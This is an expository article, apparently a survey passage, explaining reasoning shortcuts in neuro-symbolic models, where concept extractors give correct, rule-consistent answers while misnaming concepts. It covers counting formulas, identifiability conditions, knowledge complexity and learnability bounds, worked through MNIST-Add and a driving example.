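# What causes reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic learning: knowledge base, training data, loss and architecture

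## What is a reasoning shortcut, and in which models does it occur?

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules. A neural network turns raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a few symbols that a person can read, and a reasoning component applies logical or arithmetic rules to those symbols to derive an answer. This appeals to people who build systems for driving, medicine or robotics, because the answers can respect known constraints and a person can trace each answer back to named facts about the input. A reasoning shortcut occurs when such a model gives correct answers that follow from the rules, but at least some of its symbols mean something other than their names suggest. Because the answers are correct, they don't reveal the error.

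### From image to label

Most research on reasoning shortcuts concerns two-stage models. First, a *concept extractor*, a neural network, maps the input *x* to *concepts*, which are discrete, human-readable properties such as the value of a digit or the presence of a red light. It usually outputs a probability for each possible *concept vector* *c*, a combination of concept values. An *inference layer* then obtains the *label* *y* by applying the *knowledge base* *K*, which holds the rules that link concepts to labels. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call these models neuro-symbolic predictors in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

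*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task now called MNIST-Add. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the label *Y* is the sum of the two digits. The concepts *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the digits in the first and second images, and the knowledge base is the equation *Y* = *C*₁ + *C*₂. For example, the model might be trained on images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, but without labels for the individual digits.

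The other example, simplified from a driving dataset called BDD-OIA, is a car with a dashboard camera. The three yes-or-no concepts are a green light, a red light and a pedestrian. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise.

In both tasks the concepts are unlabelled, mostly because labelling them is expensive. Someone would have to mark every pedestrian and every light in every frame, whereas one stop-or-go label per frame is much cheaper. Developers therefore tend to train with *label supervision*, in which they label only the final answers and rely on the rules to guide how the model learns the concepts.

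This approach often works. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an extended version of the 2018 work, the rule-based model trained on 300 labelled pairs gave the right sum 67% of the time, compared with 24% for a conventional network. With 30,000 pairs, the gap narrowed to 97% against 93%. When the digit network from that experiment was reused for sums of two-digit numbers without further training, accuracy was 93%, compared with 95% for a model trained on such numbers. This kind of reuse depends on the network assigning each digit image its correct value, which no term in the training procedure checks directly.

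### Four ways to combine the network and the rules

Research on reasoning shortcuts has focused on four families of models. To compare them, suppose that for one frame from the car's camera, the extractor assigns probabilities of 0.9 to a red light, 0.2 to a pedestrian and 0.1 to a green light, and that the correct label is "stop".

**Probabilistic predictors**, of which DeepProbLog is the best known, treat the label's probability as a sum over everything that could explain it:

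$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c\,:\,(c,y)\,\models\, K} p(c \mid x)$$

The sum runs over the concept vectors that, together with the label *y*, satisfy the rules. If the rules allow several labels for one concept vector, the formula also needs a normalising factor. DeepProbLog multiplies the probabilities of the individual concepts, so for this frame it assigns 0.72 to a red light alone, 0.02 to a pedestrian alone and 0.18 to both. All three cases entail "stop", so their probabilities add up to 0.92 for that label. Training adjusts the network to raise the average log-probability of the labels in the training set. A label that contradicts every possible concept vector gets probability zero. The sum can have exponentially many terms, so DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a compact arithmetic circuit to keep the computation manageable.

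**The semantic loss** uses the same sum as a penalty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, devised it as an extra term for any network whose outputs ought to satisfy a logical constraint. In a neuro-symbolic predictor the constraint is the knowledge base with the true label filled in:

$$\mathrm{SL}(x,y) = -\log \sum_{c\,:\,(c,y)\,\models\, K} p(c \mid x)$$

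For the frame, this is −log 0.92, or about 0.08. Training minimises the usual error on the labels plus this penalty times a weight. The network here predicts both the concepts and the label. The rules are used only during training, so the trained model can still break them on new input. Xu and colleagues proved that this penalty is zero for any definite assignment that satisfies the constraint.

**Logic Tensor Networks** replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In the version that *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) recommends, "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, and "*a* implies *b*" becomes 1 − *a* + *ab*. These substitutions turn the whole knowledge base into a function *T*ₖ that measures how far the predicted concepts and the true label satisfy the rules. Averaged over a training set *D*, the loss is the shortfall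 from full satisfaction:

$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} T_K\big(p(C \mid x),\, y\big)$$

If the driving rule is written as two implications, one in each direction, the frame again scores 0.92, for a loss of 0.08. The agreement with probability theory is a coincidence. If *a* has a truth value of 0.9, then "*a* and *a*" has a value of 0.81, although the two statements mean the same thing. The result can therefore depend on how the rules are written, which is not the case for the two probabilistic methods.

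**Abductive learning** runs the other way, from the label back to the concepts. (Abduction is reasoning from an outcome to something that would explain it.) *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) presented the idea by analogy with the decipherment of Mayan hieroglyphs, where a scholar guesses at signs, tests the guesses against the arithmetic and revises them. In the form most common in research on shortcuts, the method takes the network's most likely concept vector, $\bar c$, and looks for the nearest one that entails the true label:

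$$\hat c = \arg\min_{c'} \, d(\bar c, c') \quad \text{subject to} \quad (c', y) \models K$$

The network then trains on $\hat c$ as if a person had supplied it. In MNIST-Add, a model that reads 4 and 4 when the label is 9 could correct itself to 4 and 5 or to 5 and 4, which tie if distance is the number of changed digits. *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees* (2023) compared choosing among such candidates at random, by probability, by distance and by averaging. The choice made little difference on two tasks with handwritten Boolean symbols, where all four methods gave classifiers with over 98% accuracy. In the driving frame, the most likely reading is a red light and no pedestrian. This already entails "stop", so there is nothing to correct, and training makes the network more confident in that reading.

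Suppose the frame actually showed a pedestrian and no red light. "Stop" would still have a probability of 0.92, both penalties would still be 0.08, and abductive learning would still give the network its own mistake as the training target. More generally, Marconato and colleagues state in their 2026 overview that once an extractor puts all its probability on a single concept vector, all four families favour the label that ordinary logic assigns to that vector. The families differ in how much computation they need, how they handle uncertain concepts and whether they enforce the rules after training, but switching between them does not correct an extractor that is confident in the wrong concepts.

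A *concept bottleneck model* also predicts its answer through named concepts, but it is trained on concept labels and usually learns the step from concepts to answer instead of taking it from a knowledge base. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that training on concept labels explicitly ties each variable to its intended meaning, but requires the annotation that many neuro-symbolic models are meant to avoid.

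### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Informally, a reasoning shortcut is a solution that fits the training labels and obeys the rules but gives at least some concepts the wrong meaning. The overview illustrates this with a toy version of MNIST-Add that has just two training examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. An extractor could read all four digits correctly. It could also read every 4 as a 3, every 5 as a 6, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4, and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

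A larger training set would rule out this particular shortcut, because the model answers 7 when shown a 4 and a 2. In the driving task, an extractor could report a red light whenever the frame contains a red light, a pedestrian or both, and never report a pedestrian. The car would still do the right thing in all four combinations of pedestrian and red light. More frames would not rule out this shortcut, even if they covered every combination many times, because the correct extractor and the faulty one produce identical labels on all of them.

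Reasoning shortcuts are easy to confuse with an older and better-known kind of shortcut in machine learning. If most of the horse pictures in a training set carry a photo agency's watermark, a classifier may learn to detect the watermark and ignore the horse. The watermark is spurious evidence because it correlates with the label in this training set but has nothing to do with horses. The fault is immediately obvious when the classifier is tested on pictures without watermarks, because its answers are wrong.

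The faulty driving model does not depend on such a coincidence. It responds to pedestrians and red lights, which should make a car stop, and its answers stay correct when the mix of scenes changes. Its error is in the names it gives to what it detects. Comparing predicted labels with true ones cannot reveal this error, however varied the test images are. The two faults can occur together if an extractor detects a watermark and classifies it as "red light", but removing the watermark would not remove the ambiguity between lights and pedestrians.

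### What survives and what breaks

According to Marconato and colleagues, reasoning shortcuts may not matter to someone who wants only correct, rule-abiding answers on the task at hand. Models with and without a shortcut can be equally accurate, and a shortcut does not disturb compliance with the knowledge base, which most of these architectures build in. However, the inference layer applies the rules to the *predicted* concepts. Marra and colleagues stress that a formal guarantee therefore carries over to what the user wanted only if the model's symbols have the meanings intended in the specification.

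Explanations suffer first. The faulty car stops for a pedestrian, and anyone who inspects its reasoning finds a red light that is not there.

Reusing a trained extractor is more dangerous. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example, in which engineers pair the car's trained extractor with a new rule for an ambulance. The rule lets the ambulance cross a red light in an emergency but still requires it to stop for people. This rule is sensible, and the inference layer applies it without error.

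| In the frame | Concept the faulty extractor reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency | What the ambulance should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | **go** | stop |
| Both | red light | stop | **go** | stop |

The column for the ordinary car contains no errors, and training and testing covered only that column. Confusing lights with pedestrians caused no errors under the old rule, which treated them alike, but it can under the new rule, which treats them differently.

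Formal verification has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. An engineer may want to prove that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so the engineer has to use a trained extractor's output as the definition. If the extractor never reports a pedestrian, the property holds trivially because no case can violate it. The proof is then valid but doesn't show whether the car stops for actual pedestrians.

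### From odd training runs to a definition

Researchers observed reasoning shortcuts several years before naming them. The overview traces them to the 2018 DeepProbLog paper, but the clear reports are in the 2019 extension. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* describes a variant of MNIST-Add with three images and no numerical label, only the requirement that the third digit be the sum of the first two. Without an additional penalty, the network soon classified every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule.

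In another experiment, the model received images of two coins, labelled only "same" or "different". The experimenters expected four equally good solutions, since the two networks could swap heads with tails and could also swap which coin each read. Of 100 runs, 56 reached no solution, 11 reached the intended one and 33 reached one of the others. The intended solution therefore made up one in four of the successful runs, as expected by chance. In a simplified poker game, the model misclassified cards in 4 of 10 runs, either swapping queens and aces or merging queens and kings into one class.

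A related line of work began with SATNet, a neural-network layer that infers logical rules from examples instead of being given them. Its creators reported that it solved 63% of test Sudoku puzzles from images of the digits. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; study from 2020) found that the training code had leaked the identity of the digit images to the network. Accuracy fell to 0% once the leak was closed. The paper linked this failure to the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how symbols come to be about things in the world. The failure is related to reasoning shortcuts but is not strictly one, because a model that takes a reasoning shortcut gets right answers in the wrong way, and SATNet solved no test puzzles without the leak.

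*Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) reports that SATNet performed identically, without retraining, when the codes for the digits in non-visual Sudoku were permuted. This is expected because the rules don't depend on which symbol is which, so a solved Sudoku stays valid if all its 3s and 7s are swapped. The paper's remedy was to cluster the images before training and then learn which cluster went with which code. This raised accuracy on the leak-free visual task from 0% to about 65%.

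*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" in a study of models that learn a sequence of tasks. In one task, the model decides whether two objects have the same colour. The first round of training used only grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue ones. A model can do perfectly in both rounds with just two colour concepts, by assigning each new colour to one of the old concepts, but it will then fail on a later task that puts, say, a red object next to a green one. The paper also proves why training does not correct this. A DeepProbLog model reaches the highest possible likelihood exactly when, for every training example, it puts all its concept probability on concept vectors that satisfy the rules for that example's label. The intended concepts meet this condition, but other concepts may meet it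 too.

A few months later, in the paper with the ambulance example, Marconato and colleagues defined a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts that achieves the maximum likelihood on the training set but differs from the true distribution. The maximum-likelihood condition distinguishes shortcuts from ordinary bad training. A model below the maximum can improve with more examples or better optimisation, whereas a model with a shortcut is already at the optimum. The definition also makes it possible to count the shortcuts in a given task, using a formula that depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective and the design of the extractor.

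## How does counting the possible solutions reveal four causes?

A reasoning shortcut scores as well in training as the intended solution. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues worked out how many shortcuts a task has by counting the ways a model can rename combinations of concepts. A task with finitely many concept values has finitely many of these renamings. Counting networks would not work, because infinitely many settings of the weights produce the same concepts. Four parts of the resulting formula can differ between tasks or models, and these are the four causes of reasoning shortcuts.

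### From networks to remappings

The true concept vector *g* describes what the input shows, and the learned vector *c* is the extractor's output. A *concept remapping* α maps each true vector to a learned one. The intended remapping is the identity, α(*g*) = *g*. In the car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights, α leaves "neither" and "red light" unchanged but maps both "pedestrian" and "pedestrian and red light" to "red light".

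An extractor works on images, however, and it may treat two images with the same true concepts differently. The definition therefore takes an average:

$$\alpha(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*(x \mid g)}\,[f(x)]$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the extractor's probability distribution over concept vectors for the input *x*, and the average is over all inputs whose true concepts are *g*. Suppose the extractor confidently reports a pedestrian in 70% of the frames that show only a pedestrian, and a red light in the other 30%. Then α maps "pedestrian" to a distribution with weight 0.7 on "pedestrian" and 0.3 on "red light".

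A remapping α is *deterministic* if it sends each true vector to a single learned vector with probability one. An average of probabilities can equal one only if practically all of them equal one, so a deterministic α fixes the extractor's output on practically every input. Each deterministic remapping therefore corresponds to exactly one way of assigning learned vectors to inputs, however many settings of the network's parameters produce it, so we can count remappings instead of networks. A mixed remapping, like the one with weights 0.7 and 0.3, can come from many different extractors.

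The rules also define a function, β\*, that maps a concept vector to its label. For an input with true concepts *g*, the correct label is β\*(*g*) and the model's label is β\*(α(*g*)).

### The counting formula

The number of deterministic reasoning shortcuts in a task is

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathrm{Vert}(\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{F}})} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)} \beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \Big\} - 1$$

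The sum runs over all the deterministic remappings that the extractor can represent. A remapping contributes 1 if it leads to the right label for every vector in supp(*G*), and 0 otherwise. Here supp(*G*), the *support*, is the set of true concept vectors that occur in the training data. The final "−1" removes the identity, which always fits. The 2023 theorem has no "−1" because it counts all deterministic solutions, including the intended one. If *N* is above zero, the task has shortcuts.

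The rules enter the formula through β\*, and the training data through the support. The architecture determines which remappings the sum runs over. The training objective appears as the condition in braces. With label supervision, a deterministic solution is optimal exactly when it predicts every training label correctly, so the condition involves only labels. If a developer adds a term to the objective, an optimal solution must meet a further condition.

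With the rules fixed, a larger support adds equations, a richer objective adds conditions, and a more restricted architecture removes candidates, so none of these changes can raise the count. The restricted network must still be able to represent the identity, because the "−1" subtracts that solution from the sum.

The formula holds under three assumptions. First, the rules have to be correct, and the concepts have to cover everything in the input that matters for the label. A frame labelled "stop" because of a fallen tree would violate this assumption, since the driving task has no concept for trees. Second, each input has to determine its true concepts, which it doesn't if a van hides the pedestrian. Third, the rules have to give exactly one label for each concept vector, as addition does. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues note that many common benchmarks satisfy these assumptions.

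The theory also assumes unlimited, error-free training data and training that reaches the optimum, so noisy labels or a small sample cannot explain the counted shortcuts.

### Two bits, counted by hand

The overview illustrates the formula with a task whose possible solutions can be counted by hand. The input shows two handwritten bits, and the label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The rules therefore assign label 0 to the pairs 00 and 11, and label 1 to 01 and 10.

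Suppose first that the extractor can represent any remapping and that all four combinations occur in training. Each of the four true vectors can go to any of four learned vectors, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 remappings. To get label 0 right, a remapping must send 00 and 11 each to 00 or 11, which allows 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. It must also send 01 and 10 each to 01 or 10, which again allows 4 possibilities. So 4 × 4 = 16 remappings fit the labels. One is the identity, and the other 15 are deterministic shortcuts.

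One of the 15 shortcuts sends 00 and 11 to 00, and sends 01 and 10 to 01. The first learned bit is then always 0, and the second is the label. The network has computed the XOR itself and output the answer as a "concept", which the rules return unchanged.

The same reasoning works for any task with an unrestricted extractor and complete data. If the rules assign *n*ᵧ concept vectors to the label *y*, each of those vectors can go to any of the *n*ᵧ without changing the label. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, gave the resulting number of deterministic solutions, including the intended one:

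$$\prod_{y} n_y^{\,n_y}$$

For two bits, the count is 2² × 2² = 16. With three bits, each label has four concept vectors, so the count is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. For MNIST-Add, it is about 5 × 10⁷⁸.

Now change the objective. Suppose that it also requires distinct true vectors to stay distinct, for example because a second network has to reconstruct the image from the concepts. The vectors 00 and 11 can then either keep their places or trade them, and so can 01 and 10. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 remappings, three of which are shortcuts:

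- If only 01 and 10 trade places, the model reads the two bits in the wrong order.
- If both pairs trade places, it reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.
- If only 00 and 11 trade places, it makes both of these mistakes at once.

In the general formula, this requirement replaces each *n*ᵧ to the power *n*ᵧ with the factorial *n*ᵧ!, so the three-bit task still has 4! × 4! = 576 solutions.

The next case drops that requirement and changes the architecture so that the same small network reads each bit separately. This means α(*g*₁, *g*₂) = (*h*(*g*₁), *h*(*g*₂)) for a single function *h*. There are only four such functions, which keep the bit, flip it, always return 0 or always return 1. The two constant functions produce 00 or 11 for every input, which gives the wrong label for 01 and 10. The flip is the one remaining shortcut. It always gives the right label, because two flipped bits differ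 exactly when the original bits did. Restoring the requirement that distinct vectors stay distinct would not remove it, because the flip doesn't merge any vectors.

Training the shared network only on 00 and 11 shows the effect of the data. Both inputs have the label 0. A shared function always maps equal bits to equal bits, so all four functions fit, and the number of shortcuts rises from one to three. The extra requirement would help here by excluding the two constant functions, but the flip would remain.

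The last change replaces the XOR rule with the sum of the bits and keeps the shared network. The combination 00 has the label 0, so *h*(0) + *h*(0) = 0 and therefore *h*(0) = 0. The combination 11 has the label 2, so *h*(1) + *h*(1) = 2 and *h*(1) = 1. Only the identity is left, so no shortcuts remain. Under XOR, the same two combinations left three shortcuts.

The sum does not remove all shortcuts without help from the architecture, however. An unrestricted extractor can still confuse 01 with 10, since both add up to 1. The number of deterministic shortcuts for each case is as follows:

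| Extractor, objective and data | XOR | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Any remapping, labels only, all four combinations | 15 | 3 |
| Any remapping, distinct vectors stay distinct, all four combinations | 3 | 1 |
| Shared network, labels only, all four combinations | 1 | 0 |
| Shared network, labels only, 00 and 11 | 3 | 0 |

MNIST-Add behaves like the sum of two bits. If the same network reads each image, it must give a pair of 7s the same digit, so the label 14 forces it to read both as 7. The other digits follow in the same way. The number of shortcuts drops from about 5 × 10⁷⁸ to zero with no change to the rules or the labels. Whether addition allows shortcuts therefore depends on what kind of network reads the digits.

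### Why all inference layers share these shortcuts

The formula applies the rules only to definite concept vectors. All four model families follow ordinary logic on these vectors, so the count is the same for all of them. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues show this by establishing that a shortcut for one architecture is also a shortcut for the next.

If a deterministic shortcut is optimal for DeepProbLog, the extractor puts all its probability for each training example on one vector that entails the right label. The semantic loss and the loss of a Logic Tensor Network are therefore both zero, and abductive learning has nothing to correct. The result for Logic Tensor Networks requires fuzzy operators that behave like ordinary logic at 0 and 1. Operators built from *t-norms*, the standard family of fuzzy "and" operators, meet this requirement.

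### Mixed shortcuts

In a *mixed* shortcut, α spreads its probability over several learned vectors. This can happen because the extractor is uncertain about individual images. It can also happen when the extractor is confident on every image but inconsistent between them. For example, it may classify pedestrians correctly by day but as red lights at night, and the car stops in both cases. Since α averages over images, the uncertain extractor and the inconsistent one can have the same remapping.

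Mixtures are easiest to analyse for probabilistic layers, where a label's probability is a weighted sum of the probabilities of concept vectors. If two remappings both give the right label with probability 1, a mixture with weights λ and 1 − λ gives it with probability λ + (1 − λ) = 1. A single deterministic shortcut therefore creates infinitely many mixed ones, because it can be mixed with the identity in any proportion.

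Conversely, Marconato and colleagues proved that under the three assumptions, every optimal solution is a mixture of deterministic ones. A label has probability 1 only if all the concept probability is on vectors that entail it, and any distribution over those vectors is a weighted average of deterministic choices.

This can fail when the rules allow several labels for one concept vector. Suppose a car may turn either way when neither lane is blocked, and drivers in the training data go left half the time. An extractor could split its probability evenly between "only the left lane is blocked" and "only the right lane is blocked". It would then predict the correct fifty-fifty split, although neither reading alone would. This solution is optimal but is not a mixture of optimal deterministic solutions, so the formula does not reveal it.

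DeepProbLog and the usual version of the semantic loss cannot express some mixtures of solutions because they multiply the probabilities of the individual concepts. For example, given an image of 10 in the XOR task, an equal mixture of the identity and the flip should put half the probability on 10 and half on 01, so each bit is 1 with probability one half. Multiplying these probabilities instead gives a quarter to each of the four vectors, including 00 and 11, which entail the wrong label.

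Logic Tensor Networks have a different limitation. Take the statement "there is a red light or a pedestrian", and mix the two readings "only a red light" and "only a pedestrian" with weights λ and 1 − λ. In the recommended fuzzy logic, the statement's degree of truth is

$$\lambda + (1-\lambda) - \lambda(1-\lambda) = 1 - \lambda + \lambda^2$$

This is 0.75 for an even mixture and below 1 whenever both weights are above zero. Each definite reading satisfies the statement perfectly, but the network incurs a loss for mixing them. The inference layer can therefore affect whether a mixed solution is a shortcut, though it never affects whether a deterministic solution is.

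### When a count of zero is enough

If the count is zero, the task has no deterministic shortcuts, but it could still have mixed ones if the inference layer can give the right label full probability when the extractor splits its probability between concept vectors. For example, a layer might pick the most probable concept vector, apply the rules to it and ignore the rest. An extractor that gives 60% to the right vector and 40% to a wrong one would then always produce the right label with full certainty. It would be optimal even in a task where every concept vector has its own label.

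Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, exclude such layers with a condition called *extremality*. Take any two concept vectors *c* and *c*′ whose most probable labels differ, and any weight λ strictly between 0 and 1. Writing β(·)ᵧ for the probability that the layer gives to the label *y*, the condition is

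$$\max_y \beta\big(\lambda\, c + (1-\lambda)\, c'\big)_y < \max\Big(\max_y \beta(c)_y,\ \max_y \beta(c')_y\Big)$$

Under this condition, a model that splits its probability between vectors with different labels is always less confident in its answer than a model that puts all its probability on one of them. Probabilistic layers meet the condition. In MNIST-Add, an even mixture of the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2) gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of one half each, whereas either pair alone gives its own sum a probability of one. According to the 2026 overview, the condition also holds for the semantic loss and for Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators.

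The inequality has to be strict. The 2025 preprint prints "≤" where the overview has "<", but the condition has to exclude layers like the imaginary one that picks the most probable vector, and that layer satisfies the version with "≤".

Bortolotti and colleagues proved a theorem for the more general case in which the model also learns its rules, and showed that their count reduces to the 2023 formula when the rules are fixed. With fixed rules, if the three assumptions and extremality hold, a count of zero guarantees that every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the identity as its remapping. The concepts are then *identifiable*, meaning that every optimal model recovers them.

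For a probabilistic layer, this follows because every optimal solution is a mixture of deterministic optimal solutions, and when the count is zero, the identity is the only deterministic one.

The theorem lets a developer answer a question about a trained network with a finite check before training, and software can estimate the count when a task is too large to work out by hand. But with an unrestricted extractor and label supervision, even complete data brings the count to zero only if each concept vector has its own label, which Marconato and colleagues describe as seldom the case. The driving task does not meet this condition because it has eight concept vectors and only two labels.

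### What the count leaves out

The formula counts every shortcut equally, however many combinations of bits it misreads. Of the 15 shortcuts in the unrestricted XOR task, four misread one of the four combinations, six misread two, four misread three, and one, the flip, misreads all four. Using a shared network to read the bits reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one, but the one that remains is the flip, which gets every bit wrong.

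The count also includes remappings that are wrong only on combinations absent from training. Suppose an unrestricted extractor learns XOR from 00 and 11 alone. Each of these can map to either 00 or 11, while 01 and 10 can each map to any of the four combinations, so 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64 remappings fit the training data and 63 of them are shortcuts. Fifteen of the 63 map both training combinations correctly and fail only on 01 or 10. A developer with concept labels for all the training images would find no errors in those 15.

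The count also does not show how likely training is to end in each solution. If 16 solutions fit the labels, the intended one does not necessarily have a 1 in 16 chance. The successful runs in the two-coin experiment did match chance, but the formula does not require this, because it leaves out the network's initial weights, the optimiser and which functions a network learns most easily. Training could find the intended concepts in most runs of a task with thousands of shortcuts, or in no run of a task where the flip is the only shortcut.

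## When do the rules themselves leave the concepts ambiguous?

Rules leave the concepts ambiguous when several concept vectors entail the same label. A correct label then doesn't show which of those vectors the extractor should have produced.

If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are yes-or-no concepts, the rule *Y* = 2·*C*₁ + *C*₂ gives the vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11 the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the label determines both concepts. If all four combinations occur in training, there are no shortcuts even for an unrestricted extractor, because mapping any vector to a different one would produce a wrong label.

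Under *Y* = *C*₁ or *C*₂, only 00 has the label 0, while 01, 10 and 11 all have the label 1. A remapping that fits the labels must keep 00 in place, but it can send each of the other three vectors to any of the three. That makes 27 remappings, one of which is the identity, so the number of shortcuts is

$$1^1 \cdot 3^3 - 1 = 26$$

If *C*₁ is a red light, *C*₂ is a pedestrian and the label 1 means "stop", this is the driving rule without the green light. The car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights has one of these 26 shortcuts.

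Marconato and colleagues show that if the inference layer is not *injective* on the training labels, meaning that it maps two different concept vectors to the same label, then the intended extractor is not the only one that reaches the maximum likelihood, even with unlimited data. They prove this by constructing another extractor that outputs a different concept vector from the intended one wherever the label fits both.

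The number of shortcuts grows quickly. With the green light included, six vectors entail "stop" and two entail "go", so the product formula gives 6⁶ × 2² − 1 = 186,623 shortcuts. The green light doesn't affect the label under this rule, so an extractor could report it at random and the car would still drive correctly.

Idle concepts are harder to spot in a larger set of rules. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) analyses the full rules for BDD-OIA, in which 20 yes-or-no concepts determine four driving actions. The concept "follow" appears in the condition for moving forward, as an alternative to a green light or a clear road. But whenever the car does not have to stop, the road is clear, so "follow" never changes what the car does. Many concept vectors also lead to the same actions. Of the 1,048,576 possible vectors, 812,250 entail stopping without a turn, and even the rarest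 of the eight possible combinations of actions fits 294.

### Knowledge complexity

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, proposed a measure of how far the rules narrow down the concepts. The *knowledge complexity* is the expected number of concept vectors that are incompatible with the label:

$$\mathrm{KC} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c,y) \not\models K\}\Big]$$

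A higher value means that the rules exclude more concept vectors. The value is an expectation over the labels in the data, so it depends on how often each label occurs as well as on the rules. Its maximum is the number of concept vectors minus one, because the rules never exclude the true vector.

In the driving task with three concepts, "stop" is incompatible with two of the eight possible concept vectors and "go" with six. If the two labels are equally common, the knowledge complexity is (2 + 6)/2 = 4, out of a maximum of 7.

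MNIST-Add has 100 digit pairs. The sum 0 fits one pair, the sum 1 fits two, and so on up to the sum 9, which fits ten, after which the numbers fall again to one pair for the sum 18. If all pairs are equally common, a sum that fits *n* pairs has probability *n*/100, so the average number of compatible pairs is

$$\frac{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 9^2 + 10^2 + 9^2 + \dots + 1^2}{100} = \frac{670}{100} = 6.7$$

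The knowledge complexity is therefore 100 − 6.7 = 93.3, and the maximum is 99.

These values are hard to compare between tasks. If nine out of ten frames in the driving data had the label "go", the value would rise from 4 to 5.6 even though the rule stayed the same. With two equally common labels, the value is always half the number of concept vectors, because each vector fits one label and conflicts with the other. XOR and "or" both score 2 out of 3 in that case, although an unrestricted extractor has 15 shortcuts under XOR and 26 under "or".

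The measure is more useful as a threshold. Yang and colleagues compare two kinds of error, which the later overview calls the *concept risk* and the *label risk*:

$$R_C = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(g \mid x)] \qquad\qquad R_Y = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(y \mid x; K)]$$

Here *g* is the true concept vector. Yang and colleagues proved that if the knowledge complexity is below its maximum and the extractor can be any function, the concept risk can be arbitrarily large even when the label risk is zero.

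The theorem applies whenever the knowledge complexity is below its maximum, which happens as soon as one label in the data fits two concept vectors. Suppose a frame shows a pedestrian and no red light, and the extractor gives "only a red light" a probability of 0.99 and "only a pedestrian" 0.01. Both readings entail "stop", so the label has probability 1 and the label loss is zero, but the concept loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. The concept loss grows without limit as the probability of the true reading approaches zero, while the label loss stays at zero.

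The theorem depends heavily on assuming an unrestricted extractor, and it shows only that such an extractor exists, not that training will produce it. MNIST-Add scores 93.3 out of 99, so the theorem applies to it, yet it has no shortcuts when the same network reads each digit separately.

Yang and colleagues derived finite bounds for extractors that are not free to output anything. For example, suppose the highest probability that the extractor gives to any concept vector is at most η times the lowest. The expected difference between concept risk and label risk is then at most

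$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(|\mathcal{C}| - \mathrm{KC}\big) + \ln \eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\mathcal{C}|$$

where |𝒞| is the number of concept vectors. The term |𝒞| − KC is the average number of vectors that fit the label, which is 4 in the driving task and 6.7 in MNIST-Add. When every label fits just one vector, the first logarithm is zero. There is a similar bound for an extractor whose earlier training on concept labels keeps the probability of every wrong vector below a fixed limit.

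*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) notes that a small difference between the two risks does not guarantee accurate concepts. The difference can also be small when a model predicts both labels and concepts badly.

### One name for each group of images

He and Li worked directly with the concept error, under the strong assumption that the extractor gives two images the same concept exactly when the images show the same thing. All the 2s then form one group and all the 3s another, and only the groups' labels are undetermined. A network that reads each digit separately comes close to meeting this assumption if it has learned to tell the digits apart.

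Each training example now puts a condition on the names. For instance, if a 2 and a 3 have the label 5, the names of those two groups must add up to 5. Learning the concepts means solving a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which is the problem of finding values for several variables that satisfy all the conditions. He and Li proved that the task is learnable if and only if this problem has exactly one solution. "Learnable" means that, with enough examples, the concept error falls below any chosen level with high probability.

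Addition meets this condition even though most sums fit several pairs of digits, because pairs of equal digits determine every name, as they do for a shared network in MNIST-Add. Multiplication meets it for the same reason, since the square of a digit identifies the digit, even though 19 pairs have the product 0. For this kind of extractor, the rules can map many concept vectors to one label without leaving any ambiguity, provided that the labels together allow only one set of names.

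For learnable tasks, He and Li also give a sufficient number of examples:

$$N > \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\log\frac{|B|}{\varepsilon}$$

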